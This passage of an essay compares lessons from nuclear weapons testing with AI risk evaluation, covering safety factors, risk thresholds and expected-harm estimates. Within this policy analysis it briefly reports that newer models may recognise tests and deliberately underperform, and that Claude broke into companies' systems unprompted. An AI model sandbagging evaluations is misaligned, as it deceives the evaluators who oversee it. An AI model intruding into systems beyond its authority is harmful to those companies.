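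In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) treats the bomb's history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map. He warns against relying too heavily on one case and suggests studying others, such as radar and the sequencing of the human genome.

Ord's most practical advice comes from the calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. He writes that wartime secrecy meant the calculation received less outside review than a typical academic paper. He suggests two remedies that would have worked even in secret. One team could have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead, and a separate group of physicists could have analysed the problem from scratch to see whether they reached the same conclusion for the same reasons.

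He also found that wartime programmes suffered badly from simple mistakes that nobody rechecked. German scientists mismeasured a property of graphite, wrongly ruled it out for their reactors, and came to depend on heavy water, whose supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. An AI company would make the same kind of mistake if it concluded that a model could not do something and never repeated the test with better tools.

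Ord also gives an example of people using the word "conservative" in opposite senses. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Ord heard the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where AI researchers used the word to mean assuming that progress would not be faster than expected, and safety experts used it to mean allowing that it might be. An evaluator who reports a "conservative" estimate of a model's ability should therefore say which meaning applies.

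These lessons depend on how people behave when they work in secret, under pressure and with a stake in the answer. AI companies work under much the same conditions, so Ord's advice still applies despite most of the differences between bombs and models. Lessons that depend on how a bomb works are less likely to apply to AI.

### Where the two kinds of test differ

The table gives a judgement on each of the main differences.

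| Difference | Effect on AI forecasts | Nuclear lesson it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists had a tested theory and AI evaluators do not | Less reliable | A calculation can rule out a catastrophe |
| A model may behave differently because it is being tested | Less reliable | Testers can work out what a null result might have missed |
| A test is a single event, while people use a model millions of times and its developer can often withdraw it | More reliable for common failures, less for rare ones | Every precaution must be in place beforehand |
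| Companies decide, not one state | Somewhat less reliable | One authority can halt all testing after an accident |
| Harm usually needs a human user | Less reliable about harm in the world | Planners can turn an upper bound into a safe distance |

The lack of a theory matters most when someone wants to prove a negative. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) contrasts the dispute over AI with physicists' acceptance of time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, which the evidence forced on them. Nielsen says AI experts remain divided because a plausible story is not a "compelling, well-tested model". The lack of such a model also makes it hard to calculate a credible Compton constant. But Bravo's designers had a good theory and still underestimated the yield. Nielsen notes that people can have an accurate theory without knowing what follows from it.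 As far as he knew in 2023, physicists had not yet derived the standard equations of fluid flow from quantum mechanics. AI forecasts are therefore much less secure than the ignition calculation, but not necessarily worse than the Castle yield estimates.

AI evaluators must consider whether a model scored low because it recognised the test, a possibility that did not arise when Koon produced a ninth of its expected yield. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reviews Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts with written biology protocols. Claude Opus 4 multiplied the experts' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without error ranges, so the changes may be due to chance. But Anterola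 and colleagues point out that newer models are better at recognising tests, so Opus 4.6 may have underperformed. Evaluators do have the advantage that they can copy a model and run the same test a thousand times, whereas a bomb is destroyed in its first test.

Repeated testing quickly reveals common failures but not rare ones. If a model completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Over a million similar uses, that would mean up to about 3,000 failures. The developer can respond by withdrawing the model, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026, whereas nobody could remove the electrons released by the Starfish test. Developers can therefore release a model cautiously and gradually, which is impossible with an explosion.

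Withdrawal works only if the developer notices the problem and still controls the model. Anterola and colleagues include a number for exposure in their estimates of harm, set at 1 for a model the public can use through a company's servers and lower for one with restricted access. It can exceed 1 when a company publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) considers this cheap and rapid spread the key difference from nuclear technology, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. The nuclear lesson about taking precautions beforehand applies almost unchanged to a model with published weights.

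Dividing decisions among several companies affects what happens after a forecast more than the forecast itself. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind defined its cyberattack threshold by expected harm, while OpenAI defined its own by what a model can do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A company with a weak threshold pressures its rivals to weaken theirs. But rival companies and outside evaluators can also test similar models and notice each other's mistakes. The secrecy around Castle made that kind of checking much harder.

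Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, see a more basic difference in who sets the limits. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks that people already accept. He also held that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies both measure the risks and decide whether to accept them.

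This is a fair criticism of the companies, but the contrast fits nuclear power better than weapons tests. The planners of Bravo chose their own limits in secret, and the people of Rongelap had no say. In that respect, weapons testers resembled today's AI companies more closely than Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge.

They also call the parallels between nuclear proliferation and AI development "largely unfounded", partly because AI "is not itself a weapon". A bomb's fallout reached Rongelap without further human action, but a model that explains how to make a weapon does harm only if someone decides to make one and succeeds. The difficulty of making one offers some protection, as the laboratory trial with novices suggests, but it also makes the harm harder to predict. Anterola and colleagues point out that estimates of cybercrime can be checked against recorded attacks, whereas sophisticated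 biological attacks have been so rare that forecasters have almost nothing to check against. The difference between bombs and AI is smaller when a model acts by itself, as when Claude broke into real companies' systems without a malicious user telling it to.

### Would a safety factor have been enough?

Engineers have a simpler way to handle errors like the one at Bravo. They routinely design structures to bear several times the expected load, and they call the multiple a safety factor. With a factor of three, planners would have prepared for a Bravo yield of 18 megatons, which would have covered the actual 15. The same factor, applied to the first estimates, would have covered every Castle shot, with Romeo coming closest to the limit at 11 megatons against an allowance of 12. The added precaution would have been modest, since tripling the yield increases the distance for a given blast strength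 by only about 44% (∛3 ≈ 1.44).

A factor of three would not always have been enough, even for yield. Ord reports that a British committee in 1941 expected an atomic bomb to release about 3.6 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13, partly because it contained more uranium than the committee had assumed. The committee also underestimated the cost of a factory for such bombs by a factor of more than 40.

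A larger yield estimate would not have protected Rongelap either, because the atoll was outside the predicted fallout even when scientists used Bravo's real yield. Tripling the expected lifetime of an artificial radiation belt would have raised the estimate from weeks to months, but the Starfish belt lasted for years. A safety factor protects against parameter errors, meaning wrong values for the quantity it multiplies.

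For AI, it is unclear which quantity a safety margin should multiply. Three times a score of 40% is 120%, which is impossible. The size of a change also depends on how the score is expressed. When a better setup raised GPT-6 Astra's best result on the puzzle games from 62.7% to 99.9%, its score rose by a factor of 1.6, but the share it failed fell by a factor of more than 350. An evaluator who had allowed for a factor of three would have covered the change in the score but fallen far short of the change in the failure rate.

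Regulators have asked for safety margins anyway. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, companies must define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they must also quantify a safety margin that reflects gaps in their evaluations and the chance that someone will get round the safeguards. METR (2025) includes "appropriate safety margins" in a template based on the code. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that each company still chooses how much risk it will accept. A company with a large margin may therefore protect people less than one with a small margin and a stricter limit.

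A margin is also of little use if evaluators cannot tell whether a model has reached the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has reached them. Anthropic has not met this standard. Anterola and colleagues quote its April 2026 admission that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

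They propose expected harm as a common unit for misuse. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. Because the result is an amount of money or a number of casualties, a company could sensibly multiply it by three.

The inputs are uncertain by more than the safety factor. One estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. These figures measure different things, but a forecaster who started from the wrong one would be off by a factor of 30. Anterola and colleagues say that their figures for how much AI adds are only illustrations. For biological attacks, they divide the path to harm into six stages that must all succeed.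 If the true chance of success at each stage is 20% higher than the estimate, the overall chance is about three times as high (1.2⁶ ≈ 3), which uses up the whole safety factor. They also warn that an estimate will be too low if it allows for only one route at a stage where attackers can choose between several.

A safety factor works better for AI that speeds up AI research, where Anterola and colleagues measure the rate of progress against its earlier trend. METR estimates that Anthropic's rate has doubled, and a safety factor of 1.5 would raise that estimate to the top of METR's range. But this measurement detects a speed-up only after it has begun.

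Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* that techniques for assessing hardware risks do not suit AI-based systems. The safety factor illustrates one reason. An engineer can choose a safety factor for steel because people have loaded thousands of beams until they broke and measured how much the strength of steel varies. AI evaluators could start a similar record by noting how much each model's score rises in the year after its release as people find better ways to use it. For the next model, they could then lower the score that triggers safeguards by enough to cover most of the past rises. This margin would be based on experience even without a unit of harm. But like the margins in Bravo's fallout forecast, it would cover only the kinds of error that someone had thought to measure.
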